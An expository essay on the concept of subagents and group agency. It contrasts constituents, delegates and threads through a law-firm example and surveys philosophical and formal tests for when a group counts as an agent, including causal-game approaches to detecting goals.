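# Group agents and subagents: when many parts act as one agent, and what counts as a part

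## What is meant by a subagent

A group agent is a group that behaves as a single agent. It pursues goals and acts on something like beliefs, and an outsider can often predict what it will do without following each of its members. Companies and governments are the usual examples, but biologists also ask whether ant colonies are group agents, and computer scientists ask the same about collections of programs. Many writers call the parts of a group agent "subagents". *What is a subagent?*, an online explainer, defines a subagent as a part with agent-like properties of its own within a larger system or agent. Its examples are the people who work for a corporation and the parts of a human mind that interfere with each other. Other writers use the word for a helper to which an agent assigns a task.

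A small law firm has parts of all these sorts. Its partners, Ames, Bell and Cole, decide larger questions by majority vote. A client wants the firm to take a negligence case on contingency, so the firm will be paid only if the client wins. Much depends on one witness, so the partners hire Dunn, a private investigator, to find out whether she is reliable. Cole is undecided. On the way home she argues for taking the case, then against it, and the ambitious and cautious lines of thought differ so much in temper that she half thinks of them as two people. The partners make up the firm, Dunn works for it, and the two lines of thought are both in Cole's head.

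### Constituents, delegates and threads

*Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* (plex, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how a mind starts smaller processes to do jobs for it and controls some of them more tightly than others. A commenter on the essay found the word "subagent" "quite conflated", because people use it to mean the constituent parts of an emergent group actor, a process to which an agent has delegated something (and which it may have created for the purpose), or the threads or personas in a reasoning scheme built to contain several. The commenter allowed that there might be other meanings.

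The commenter then suggested replacements. A "delegate" is a system that somebody creates or conditions to do a particular thing, and the "principal" is the actor who delegates. A delegate with a fair amount of autonomy can be called a "delegate agent", and a more mechanical one a "delegate process". A local search or computation that takes no action outside the system could be called a "subprocess". The commenter wanted to reserve "subagent" for the members of a group actor, but doubted that this usage would prevail.

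In reply, plex said that the existing words are adequate because "agent" and "subagent" each name one crisp abstraction that takes various forms, rather than several different things. For "agent", plex pointed to a definition from DeepMind researchers (given below), and for "subagent", to *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of essays on the psychology of inner conflict.

This view has some merit. A good definition of agency should apply at every scale, and a subagent is then simply an agent inside, or under, another agent. But we still need to know how the smaller agent relates to the larger one, and the commenter's terms describe that relation. The exchange is also an example of the confusion over the word "subagent", since one party would reserve it for the members of groups, while the other takes its meaning from a literature about the inside of a single mind.

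In the plainer vocabulary, Bell is a constituent of the firm, meaning an agent who is one of its members. Dunn is the firm's delegate, and the firm is his principal. Cole's cautious line of thought is a thread, a term that also covers drives and personas within one mind or one model's reasoning. Four questions show how differently these parts behave.

| | Constituent (Bell) | Delegate (Dunn) | Thread (Cole's caution) |
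|---|---|---|---|
| Where do its goals come from? | From her own life; the firm did not supply them | For this job, from the firm; he has others of his own | From Cole's memories, drives and way of posing the question |
| Can it act on the world itself? | Yes, and at times in the firm's name | Yes, within the authority the firm grants | Only through Cole |
| Would it exist without the whole? | Yes | Dunn would; a program started for the job would not | No |
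| What happens when the whole changes its mind? | She keeps her opinion and may argue on, or leave | His task changes or ends | It loses its hold on what Cole does, and may fade or come back |

The entries for goals need some care. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake and has no cocoa powder. Getting cocoa becomes a goal, but it matters only as far as it helps with the cake. The witness's reliability matters to the firm in the same way, but it need not to Dunn, who also wants his fee, a good name in the trade and an evening at home. This is one reason a principal's work does not end with giving the order. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (Spinellis, 2026) lists what else that work involves, for both human and AI delegates: granting only the authority the job needs, monitoring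 progress, verifying what comes back and remaining accountable for it.

The entries on changing one's mind differ most sharply. In an example from *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a process that wants caffeine settles on coffee and starts a subprocess to get some. The coffee machine is broken, so the parent process decides on tea. The coffee subprocess should then stop, not keep pushing for a walk to the coffee shop or sabotage other processes to get one. That standard is sensible for a delegate but poor for a constituent. If the firm votes two to one against the case and Bell still thinks the vote was a mistake, she isn't malfunctioning. She can raise the matter again next month, or leave the firm and take the case herself.

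Whether a constituent could exist without the whole depends on the group. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill, in lecture notes on joint action, defines an aggregate subject as a subject with proper parts who are themselves subjects, and compares it to the Portuguese man o' war, a sea animal composed of polyps. The polyps cannot live apart, but law partners can. Since people do not fasten themselves together as polyps do, Butterfill asks how a human aggregate is possible. Not every gathering of agents has constituents in this sense. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue between a researcher and the language model Claude, the model gives a crowd in a shopping mall as a likely non-example, because the shoppers do not really coordinate or decide anything together.

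Constituent, delegate and thread are relations rather than fixed kinds of being, and one being can stand in several of them. If the partners send Ames to sign a lease for the firm, she is its constituent and, while doing that job, also its delegate. Employees of a large corporation are in much the same position all year round. The coffee subprocess is a delegate inside a mind, so it could also be called a thread. The prefix "sub" does not imply less power, since Bell may be far richer and better connected than the village choir of which she is a constituent.

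Sometimes an argument needs two of these relations at once. In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, Schrage (2026) takes from the economist Thomas Schelling the idea that a self is several players, present and future, who share a body but don't always share preferences. Schrage argues that when such a person delegates tasks to AI, every delegated action strengthens some human capacities and weakens others. The question in the title applies to someone like Cole. An assistant that drafts her letter accepting the case serves her ambition against her caution, though both are hers. Explaining this conflict requires different terms for the assistant and the ambition, so "subagent" can't name both.

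### An inference that fails

Suppose someone argues as follows. The partners are subagents of the firm, and each has a vote. Dunn is also a subagent of the firm, so he ought to have a vote, or the firm at least owes him an explanation of why he doesn't.

Few people would make this mistake about a law firm, because most know roughly how one works. The partners vote because, under their agreement, their joint decision is the firm's decision. Dunn's opinion of the case may well change how they vote, but only as evidence. The same mistake would give Cole two votes, one for each side of the argument in her head, and they would cancel out. The reverse mistake is also possible. Someone who has learned from delegates that a good subagent drops its goal when told to might conclude that Bell should stop minding once her partners have outvoted her.

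Readers have no such everyday knowledge to catch the error when the example is an ant colony, a brain or a set of cooperating programs. *What is a subagent?* makes a small version of this error. It introduces subagents through employees and parts of the mind, then says that an AI system may contain subagents too, and that people would then have to make sure these are also aligned with human values. That may be true, but the task would depend on the kind of subagent. For a delegate, people would check its instructions and whether it follows them. For constituents, they would also have to look at how the separate goals combine, and for threads it is not obvious that there is anything separate to align.

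Some claims do apply to both Bell and Dunn, whatever their relation to the firm. For example, both are likely to work harder if their pay depends on the outcome, because each of them is an agent. For claims of this sort, plex's single abstraction is enough. Claims about votes, loyalty or survival depend on the relation, so anyone making them has to specify which relation they mean.

### Agents, beliefs and utilities

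"Agent" is also ambiguous. In law and economics, an agent is a representative who acts for a principal. In that sense Dunn is the firm's agent, but Bell is not anyone's agent when she thinks over her own career. In the software industry, an agent is a kind of AI system, though people disagree about which kind. The developer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions from Twitter users and had a language model sort them into 13 groups. In September 2025 he settled on his own definition, a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The next month he came across OpenAI's definition, a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user, which brings back the idea of a representative. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, deliberately joins the two senses by applying the economics of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency to AI systems that plan and carry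 out tasks.

The widest sense covers anything that pursues goals, but people can apply the word "agent" too freely. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does, and researchers in the field conventionally call any resulting system an "agent". In *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, TurnTrout (2023) objects that this assumes the system pursues goals, when researchers still need to find out which kinds of training produce such systems. The essay recommends the neutral word "policy".

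Decision theory gives the pursuit of goals an exact form, which can be applied to the firm's choice. If the firm takes the case and wins, it clears 200,000 dollars after costs. If it loses, it is out 100,000. If it declines, routine work in the same months brings in 50,000. Decision theory treats a belief as a probability. Ames thinks the client has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so for her the case is worth 0.6 × 200,000 − 0.4 × 100,000 = 80,000 on average, which is more than the 50,000 from routine work. Dunn then reports that the witness has changed her story twice. Cole lowers her estimate to 40 per cent, which makes the case worth only 20,000 to her. Taking the case is the better choice only if the chance of winning is above 50 per cent. Ames and Cole want the same thing, and they disagree about the case only because their estimates of that chance differ.

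The example has so far used money to measure what the partners care about, but it doesn't have to. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent favours it, and the agent picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Suppose Bell has no savings, and the loss feels to her twice as bad as its size in dollars. Even at Ames's 60 per cent, the case is then worth 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 200 = 40 on Bell's scale (in thousands), against 50 for routine work, so she declines. Her choice depends on the gaps between the numbers as well as their order, but not on the unit, since doubling every number on her scale would leave all her choices the same. A bigger number for Bell than for Ames therefore doesn't show that Bell cares more, which is a problem for any attempt to find the firm's utility by adding up the partners'.

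An agent's best response is the choice that maximises its expected utility given what the other agents do. Suppose the opposing company can hire an expert, which would cut the client's chances from 60 to 40 per cent. If the partners care only about average profit, the firm's best response is to take the case when the company hires no expert and decline it when the company does. The partners also respond to one another. If Ames votes for the case and Bell votes against it, Cole's vote decides the outcome, so her best response is to vote according to her own judgement. If Ames and Bell both vote in favour, Cole's vote can't change the outcome, so either vote is a best response if she cares only about the outcome.

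Few people, and no firms, calculate expected utility before every decision. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *We are confused about agency* calls expected utility maximisation the current paradigm of agency, and thinks its anomalies and limitations point to a much better one yet to be found. The current paradigm can still help predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". Someone playing against a chess program expects it to protect its queen, without needing to know anything about its code. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Agency*, the more of an agent something is, the better its goals predict its actions.

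A test based only on prediction may count too many things as agents. A rock that blocks a stream, for example, behaves exactly as it would if it wanted to hold back the water. plex prefers the definition in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022), under which an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would lie where it is even if that let the water through. Dunn is an agent, because he would stop questioning neighbours if he learned nothing by doing so.

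The same test separates what an agent is trying to do from what it merely causes. Dunn's questions make the neighbours nervous, but he would still ask them if they didn't, so he is not trying to make anyone nervous. Kenton and colleagues regard their proposal as either a rival to the intentional stance or a more precise version of it, depending on how one interprets the stance.

All of these definitions apply most easily to a single person or machine. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) extends the predictive approach to groups, counting a group as a collective agent if treating it as one helps to predict what it does. Most earlier accounts required more, such as that the members form mental models of one another. By the predictive standard, the law firm would qualify if an outsider who knew its aims and its view of the witness could predict that it will turn the case down, without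 hearing what Ames, Bell and Cole said to each other.

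## Tests for whether a group is an agent

The law firm is an easy case because it has only three partners, who vote and could write down their aims on one page. Larger and looser groups are harder, and the tests that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed for them sometimes give conflicting results. Three examples show the differences most clearly: the pedestrians on a busy street, a colony of ants looking for a new nest, and an airline.

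### Prediction from outside

Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", that is, by attributing beliefs and desires to it. We can also predict things from the physical stance, as when we predict a volcano by the laws of nature, or from the design stance, as when we assume that an alarm clock will do what its maker built it to do. Attributing beliefs and desires is justified only if it lets us predict more, or with less effort, than these other stances do.

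Treating an airline as an agent helps predict what it will do. If the price of fuel doubles, someone who assumes that the airline wants profit and knows about the price will expect higher fares and fewer flights on half-empty routes. She doesn't need to know who sits on the pricing committee. The same assumption helps her predict how the airline will respond to a new rival, a landing tax or an available slot at a crowded airport. Economists make this assumption whenever they model a firm as a rational actor. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human does.

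The ant colony passes this test for a narrower range of behaviour. *Hierarchical Agency* suggests that goals such as surviving, growing and protecting the queen might predict what a colony does better than the interactions of single ants would. That is plausible for a colony whose nest has just cracked open. If there are two empty cavities nearby, a biologist can predict, without watching individual ants, that the colony will probably move to the better one. But a colony has few goals, and they don't predict much of its behaviour outside nest-hunting, foraging and defence.

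The pedestrians fail the test because, although rain will send them under the shop awnings, we can predict that from each person's wish to stay dry, without ascribing a wish to the group. List also excludes some groups that cooperate far more. When workers strike or villagers join to provide a public good, he thinks the individuals remain the agents, even if they share intentions. A trade union, however, is a standard example of a group agent. It can call a strike, settle it and turn to pensions the next year. Its members may quarrel about all of this, but List doesn't count that against the union's agency as long as we still need to ascribe agency to it to explain what it does overall.

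That proviso is also the basis of List's argument that group agents are real. He argues that social scientists can't explain what some organised groups do without ascribing agency to them, and that needing a property to explain how something behaves gives us provisional grounds for thinking it has that property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on the same grounds. On this view, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" need not be shorthand for a claim about its managers or shareholders.

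The claim about what social scientists need is more doubtful. It is probably false of the law firm, since anyone who sat in on the partners' discussion could explain the vote without mentioning what the firm wants. Nobody could explain an airline with 20,000 employees that way, but perhaps only because we lack the time and patience. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, considers the philosopher Manuel Velasquez's objection the strongest sustained one. Velasquez holds that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, whose conscious minds literally contain beliefs and purposes, while the corporation has them only "as if". Dennett's test can't settle this, because a company with as-if beliefs would be exactly as predictable as one with real beliefs. The distinction therefore hardly matters to an investor predicting what the airline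 will do next, but it matters a good deal to someone deciding whether the airline itself deserves blame.

### States inside the group

In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit say that an agent must have internal states that represent how things are, internal states that motivate it (its desires or preferences), and a capacity to process these states and act on them. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), a discussion of the book, describes the three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient.

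Pettit illustrates the conditions with a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. The robot has to register each bottle's size, shape, distance and direction and adjust its movements to suit. A machine that swung its arm the same way every time could right a bottle only if the bottle lay in the right spot. Groups also differ in how well they can adapt to circumstances. Four strangers who lift a car off a cyclist share a goal for two minutes, whereas a fire brigade could have freed him from under a car, a tree or a collapsed wall.

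The airline easily meets the conditions. Its accounts and demand forecasts represent the world, its budgets and targets motivate it, and its managers, crews and booking software turn the two into flights. As Fourie recounts, the philosopher Peter French traced corporate agency to a corporation's internal decision structure. This consists of an organisational chart and rules for making decisions, and it combines the intentions and acts of individual people into a corporate decision. Virginia Held similarly argued that a group with a decision procedure can be morally responsible, but that a random collection of people can't.

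Rock ants have no organisational chart, but the way they recruit nestmates partly serves the same function when they choose a nest. Scouts recruit sooner to a good cavity than to a poor one, so the better site fills faster. Once enough ants have gathered there, they start carrying over the rest of the colony. The number of ants at each site works like a belief about which is better, although no single ant needs to have visited both. A separate state that works like a desire is harder to find. The colony's preference for dark cavities with narrow entrances shows only in how soon the scouts recruit, which is also what builds up the belief. The colony therefore meets all three conditions only if one state can serve as both belief and desire.

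A group can also be predictable without having the right internal states. Suppose a shell company exists on paper to hold one man's yacht. We can accurately predict its purchases and changes of address by assuming that it wants to avoid tax. But it is the owner or his accountant who knows tax law and wants to avoid tax. The company passes Dennett's test, but it has no beliefs or desires of its own.

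How often the two tests disagree depends on how strictly we read List and Pettit's conditions. They describe a representational state as one that plays the role of depicting the world, but this leaves unclear when a forecast in a spreadsheet plays that role for an airline and when it is just a saved file. If it plays the role whenever treating it that way is useful to us, their test gives the same results as Dennett's. On a stricter reading, it plays the role only if a different forecast would change what the airline does. We could check that, and it would exclude forecasts that nobody reads.

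### A commitment to rational unity

The philosopher Carol Rovane has a more demanding test. In *The Bounds of Agency*, from the late 1990s, she argues that an agent exists where there is a commitment to overall rational unity. This commitment means treating a set of beliefs and aims as a single point of view by trying to remove contradictions, ranking the aims, and acting on the conclusion that follows from weighing everything together. People take on the commitment for projects that require it. On her view, sharing a body is neither necessary nor enough to make a single agent.

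This means the number of agents need not match the number of human beings. A man might be a ruthless landlord on weekdays and volunteer for a tenants' charity at weekends. If the clash bothers him and he tries to resolve it, he is one agent. But if each life has its own projects, and nothing he cares about in one ever counts as a reason in the other, Rovane's view allows that two agents share his body. Several people can also form one agent. Ames, Bell and Cole could do so for the firm's business if they pooled everything they know and want that bears on it, and reasoned from the pool. Counting votes would not be enough, since majority voting can leave a group with judgments that contradict one another (the discursive dilemma). A group committed to rational unity would have to notice the contradiction and repair it.

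Whether the airline is an agent in this sense depends on how it reaches its decisions. If the finance and safety departments argue until they have a policy that both can defend, the airline has a good claim to being an agent. If each department pursues its own targets and the chief executive approves whatever they propose, the airline is several smaller agents. The pedestrians fail again, and this time the ant colony does too, because neither the colony nor any ant can recognise a contradiction as a fault to fix.

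Inconsistency also matters differently under Rovane's test. Suppose the airline orders 40 new jets while planning to shrink. From Dennett's intentional stance, this only makes the airline harder to predict. By Rovane's standard, the airline has broken its own commitment, and we can reasonably criticise it for that. Her test therefore suits questions about responsibility better. However, a cat probably isn't an agent in her sense, even though we can predict its behaviour quite well from what it wants.

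### Choices that no goal would explain

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a mathematical test in a review of *Hierarchical Agency*. She calls her model extremely simplistic, but it gives definite answers. It has a set of possible decisions, a set of possible worlds, a set of outcomes, and a known process G that gives the probability of each outcome o for a decision d in a world w. We can ascribe intent to a decision d* only if it is the uniquely best option under some utility function u on the outcomes and some belief ζ, where ζ(d) is the agent's probability distribution over worlds if it makes decision d. This means that d* alone maximises the expected value of u(o), where w follows ζ(d) and o follows G(d, w). Because the belief can vary with the decision, an agent may think that the world will be different if it decides differently.

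Suppose first that there is only one possible world, so the agent knows the chances each decision would bring. The law firm could win the case, lose it, or have a quiet year of routine work. These outcomes can be shown as the corners of a triangle. Each point in the triangle represents a chance for each outcome, and the nearer the point is to a corner, the more likely that outcome is. If the firm prepares well and takes the case, its chance of winning is 60 per cent, which is a point on the side between "win" and "lose", slightly nearer to "win". If it takes the case without preparing, the chance is 40 per cent, which is a point on the same side, slightly nearer to "lose". Declining the case is the "routine" corner. The partners could also toss a coin to choose between preparing well and declining, and this option lies halfway between those two points.

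Now put a pin in each of the four points and stretch a rubber band around them. The band and the area inside it form the convex hull of the options. A utility function picks out a direction across the triangle, because expected utility rises steadily as the chances shift towards the outcomes the agent favours. If we slide a ruler across the hull in that direction, square to its path, the last pin it touches is the best option. An exposed point is one that the ruler can touch last and alone, for at least one direction. Kosoy's claim is that, with a single possible world, we can ascribe intent to a decision exactly when it is an exposed point of the hull. (Strictly, no other decision may share its pin.)

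The coin toss is not an exposed point, because it lies on the straight line between preparing well and declining. Its value is the average of theirs, so it can't be better than both, and whenever it is among the best options, those two are equally good. The other three options pass, including taking the case without preparation, which would be the best choice for a firm that wanted to lose.

The same method can give different answers for a pair of agents and for its members. Suppose two agents can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a fair coin, and both flip. To judge the first agent alone, we treat the second agent's choice as part of the world. The first agent might be playing matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose it wants a match and believes its opponent can outguess it. It expects tails from the opponent if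 it chooses heads, heads if it chooses tails, and a flip if it flips. Flipping is then uniquely best, because it gives a one-half chance of a match, while heads and tails give none. The second agent's flip has a similar explanation, except that this agent wants the coins to differ. Both explanations require the agent to believe that its opponent's choice varies with its own, since otherwise flipping would be worth only the average of heads and tails.

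When we treat the pair as one agent, there is no opponent left. Two fair flips give each of the four possible outcomes (two heads, two tails, and one of each in either order) a chance of one quarter. Whatever utilities we assign to the outcomes, the flips are worth their average, so flipping can't be uniquely best. The pair therefore has no intent, even though each agent does. Suppose instead that the first agent chooses heads and the second chooses tails. If we assign that outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0, the choice is worth 1, while any combination that includes a flip is worth at most a half and every other combination is worth 0. The choice is uniquely best, so the pair has intent, as do both members.

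A group that chooses at random can still have a purpose. Partners who pick employees to audit by lot may want to keep everyone honest, and Kosoy's model allows for this if the employees' responses are part of the world. But the model is much better at excluding groups than at identifying them. Suppose a woman in Oslo lays a coin on her desk heads up, and a man in Lima who has never heard of her lays one tails up. They are also at a corner, so the model implies that they have collective intent. Kosoy thinks a full theory would need much more mathematics, and a better account of single agents first.

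### One description for the whole and its parts

Jan Kulveit, the researcher who talks with Claude in *Hierarchical Agency*, leads a group called Alignment of Complex Systems. He uses Dennett's test to decide whether a group is an agent, but admits that he has no fully satisfactory answer. He is mainly interested in cases where both the whole and its parts pass the test, meaning that it is useful to treat each as an agent. He thinks we lack good mathematics for such cases. He wants a theory in which the whole and the parts are mathematical objects of the same type, so that it also applies to groups of groups, and in which these objects have something like goals and beliefs. The theory should allow different beliefs at different levels, since an airline may act on a forecast that few of its employees believe. It should also allow goals about other levels, as when a corporation wants its employees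 to be more loyal.

Kosoy's model meets the first of these demands because it describes any set of agents, like a single agent, by decisions, worlds and outcomes. Kulveit finds gaps in the better-known theories. Game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries. Social choice theory, which studies voting and similar procedures, goes from the members up to the group, but it typically produces a decision or a contract rather than another agent. It also cannot easily express what the group wants from its members. Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's formalism for dividing a situation into an agent and its environment, can represent what an agent does but not what it wants.

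Kulveit explained why goals about other levels matter in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). In a cult, the members lose some of their agency to the group, until it makes sense to model them as slightly robotic people who carry out its strategy. Yet the members say they approve, and their utility functions closely match what the cult wants, so checking only for conflicting preferences would reveal nothing wrong. In a family that works well, the members can do more because they belong to it. Kulveit wants a theory that can express this difference, but doesn't claim to have one.

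The independent researcher Richard Ngo shares much of this programme but prefers the word "coalitional" to "hierarchical", and used it in the title of an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*. He points out that a hierarchical theory can still describe three layers that each do something different. Coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions, so "coalitional" suggests a theory that stays the same at every scale.

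Ngo also has a substantial reason for using the word. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get themselves, and want to merge into a single agent that maximises expected utility. According to the standard theorem, the merged agent's utility function must be a weighted average of theirs. It therefore gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets what, and the smallest incentive could lead it to give everything to either of them. It never has a reason to divide the cake fairly. Alice and Bob could also gain by lying about what they want. Ngo thinks they would do better to agree on a procedure that neither can exploit, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose.

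A procedure isn't obviously an agent. "One cuts, the other chooses" has no beliefs or goals, even though Alice and Bob do, so it fails List and Pettit's conditions. Ngo hopes that more elaborate procedures would pass. If the members of a coalition bet against one another in a prediction market, the prices could serve as the coalition's beliefs, and if they voted on what to value, the results could serve as its goals. His hypothesis, so far unconfirmed, is that agents who bargain over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this arrangement.

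In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker argues that systems made of agents don't generally act like an agent. Many of them are efficient in a weak sense, because nobody can lead them through a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. Efficiency in a stronger sense, taking every certain gain, is much rarer and disappears as soon as we start combining agents. Suppose, for example, that Ames and Bell can each veto any deal. One deal would bring Ames 3,000 dollars and cost Bell 1,000, and another would do the reverse. Each vetoes the deal that hurts her, so each misses the 2,000 dollars she would have gained from the two together. Nobody can trick them into a sure loss, but one person who owned all their money would have taken both deals.

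Other critics doubt that the parts are agents. In the comments on *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit wrote that he expects the first AI systems with general, human-level abilities to be composite in much the same way as a human mind. A commenter replied that several agents make a very poor model of a single human mind, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. We can describe a mind this way, but the description isn't very useful. The commenter expected the same of the first general AI systems. Their components would have different capacities and tendencies, but modeling them as agents would not help. Another commenter doubted that one theory could apply at every scale, because in physics, symmetries that hold in small systems can break in larger ones.

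These doubts apply to some groups more than others. The commenter and Dennett use the same standard, whether treating something as an agent is useful, and we have to apply it system by system. An airline's departments have budgets and managers who fight for them, so treating the departments as agents helps us predict the airline's internal disputes. It is much less clear what we would gain by treating the brain's visual system as an agent.

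### Thermostats and the choice of frame

The worry that predictive tests count too many things as agents is harder to dismiss for a thermostat than for the rock in the stream. We could predict that the thermostat will turn on the heating because it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is at 17, and we would be right. If that is enough to make the thermostat an agent, then learning that the airline is also an agent tells us little about it.

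Dennett accepted that the thermostat is a borderline case. He saw no sharp line between it and systems with richer beliefs, but he excluded things for which the intentional stance adds no predictive power. His example was a lectern. We could suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew that it would stay where it was. Kulveit makes the same point in terms of description length. He tells Filan that an agent is a system with a short and efficient intentional description. "The cat is chasing the mouse" replaces a very long physical description. Describing the thermostat's beliefs and desires saves almost nothing, because "below 20 degrees, switch on" is just as short.

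The objection also has a mathematical form. If a utility function gives every outcome the same number, anything a system does maximises it, so the pedestrians and the lectern both qualify as agents. Kosoy's requirement of a uniquely best choice excludes this function, because all the choices tie. (The model also needs a sensible list of alternatives, since a lectern with only one option would have a uniquely best choice by default.) But a function that assigns 1 to the exact paths the pedestrians took this morning and 0 to everything else makes their behaviour uniquely best. Kulveit's demand for brevity excludes this second function, because we could only write it down by listing every path. It is therefore no shorter than a record of what happened, and it doesn't help predict what the pedestrians will do tomorrow. By contrast, "the airline wants profit" is a short description that will still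 help predict the airline's behaviour next year.

Judgments about what is short or useful may depend on who makes them. David Abel and colleagues raise a related objection in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), arguing that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. Someone has to decide where the system ends, which events count as its actions, which goals are too trivial to count, and what counts as adapting. Suppose a contractor's staff load the airline's bags. A walkout by the loaders is a conflict within the agent if we count them as part of the airline. Otherwise it is an outside event, like fog, and the airline adapts to it by hiring another contractor.

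Some writers accept this dependence and build on it. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats calling something an agent as a form of cognitive compression that people choose because it predicts well in a particular context. *A Phylogeny of Agents* gives the example of a firm staffed entirely by AI systems. We could describe the firm as a market, as a system that predicts its inputs, or as a black box that maximises utility. Whether the firm's goals are the ones people want it to have may depend on which description we use.

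This need not make agency arbitrary. The speed of a train also depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we have chosen, there is a right answer. In a further reply, Dennett imagined Martians who could predict human behaviour from physics alone. He argued that they would not need to mention beliefs but would miss patterns that are really there. In the airline's case, they could calculate each movement of every manager's hand and still not notice that the airline would have dropped the same route if a different manager had been in charge that week.

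Enactivists, who ground agency in how living things maintain themselves, try to identify agents without relying on an observer. In the version that Fourie describes, an agent must set its own boundary, have norms that arise from its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate its exchanges with the environment. Ant colonies do fairly well by this standard. Ants recognise nestmates by smell and often attack strangers, and a colony that can't find a nest is likely to die. The airline can go bankrupt, but its boundary comes partly from company law, which other people wrote. The pedestrians' only boundary is the one we drew when we picked a street.

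Abel and colleagues argue that each condition of this kind depends on a frame. The choice of frame may make little practical difference for the ants, since almost any sensible frame will include the nestmates and exclude a rival colony, but it can change the answer for the airline and its baggage loaders. We then need a way to tell whether a simple model of the whole has left out something important about its parts. One way is to intervene on the system and see whether the simple model and the detailed one give the same results, which is the idea behind causal abstraction.

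## When many agents can be modelled as one

The tests so far rely a good deal on judgement about when it is useful to treat a group as an agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond try to replace most of that judgement with causal abstraction. They compare a detailed model of the members with a simpler one that replaces them with a single agent. The group counts as a collective agent if both models predict the same effects for a range of changes, such as a new tax. It isn't enough for the simpler model to match what the group has already done.

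### Detecting a single agent

The proposal builds on earlier definitions of a single agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. One treats the system as a device and describes directly which output follows which input. The other treats it as an agent with a particular goal and predicts what something pursuing that goal would mostly do. Each explanation starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then favours whichever makes the observed behaviour more likely, with a preference for short descriptions. A falling stone is a device, because supposing that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. The agent explanation suits AlphaGo's policy network, even though the network can play go well by reacting to each position without searching ahead, because "it wants to win" is much shorter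 than a list of the network's weights.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how goal-directed a system is. Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. An observer with no theory about the mouse gives each direction a probability of one half. A second observer, who assumes that the mouse wants the cheese but makes mistakes, does best by giving the cheese side 80 per cent. Each observer's score is the average logarithm of the probability she gave to what the mouse did. The first scores −0.69 and the second −0.50, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran to the cheese would reach 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. So would a mouse that always ran away from it, because knowing what an animal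 avoids is just as useful for prediction.

Both methods judge a system by how it behaves in its present surroundings, so they can attribute a goal to a system whose behaviour suits those surroundings only by luck. Kenton and colleagues make this objection to the first method, and MacDermott and colleagues accept that looking at behaviour under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones. *Discovering Agents* does consider interventions, since it defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, and the mouse slips the opposite way one time in four, so it heads right. If we move the cheese to the left and the mouse learns of the change, it heads left. If we leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that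 the mouse slips the opposite way three times in four, it should also head left, in order to slide right.

The same kind of experiment can distinguish a goal from a means. If we change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. But the result depends on which variables the model includes. If it leaves out the cheese, the procedure will identify position as the mouse's goal. MacDermott and colleagues face a similar problem, because by their measure any system with fixed responses is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. They therefore think we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

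### Policies as variables

Jørgensen and colleagues keep the idea that an agent adapts its policy, and express it using causal games. A causal model is a set of variables with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A causal game is a causal model in which some variables are decisions, and players choose how to make those decisions based on their utilities. For the mouse on the ice, the ordinary variables are the direction it chooses, the square it lands on, and whether it gets the cheese.

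*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a mechanism variable for each of these variables, which fixes how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for the choice of direction is the mouse's policy.

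This lets us distinguish two ways of interfering. If we move the cheese permanently and the mouse learns about it, we have changed a mechanism, and the mouse can adopt a new policy. But if we move it only once, after the mouse has settled into its habits, we have changed an ordinary variable, and the mouse will run to the wrong side. We can also replace the rule by which the agent picks its policy, which *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) treats as an intervention on the decision's mechanism.

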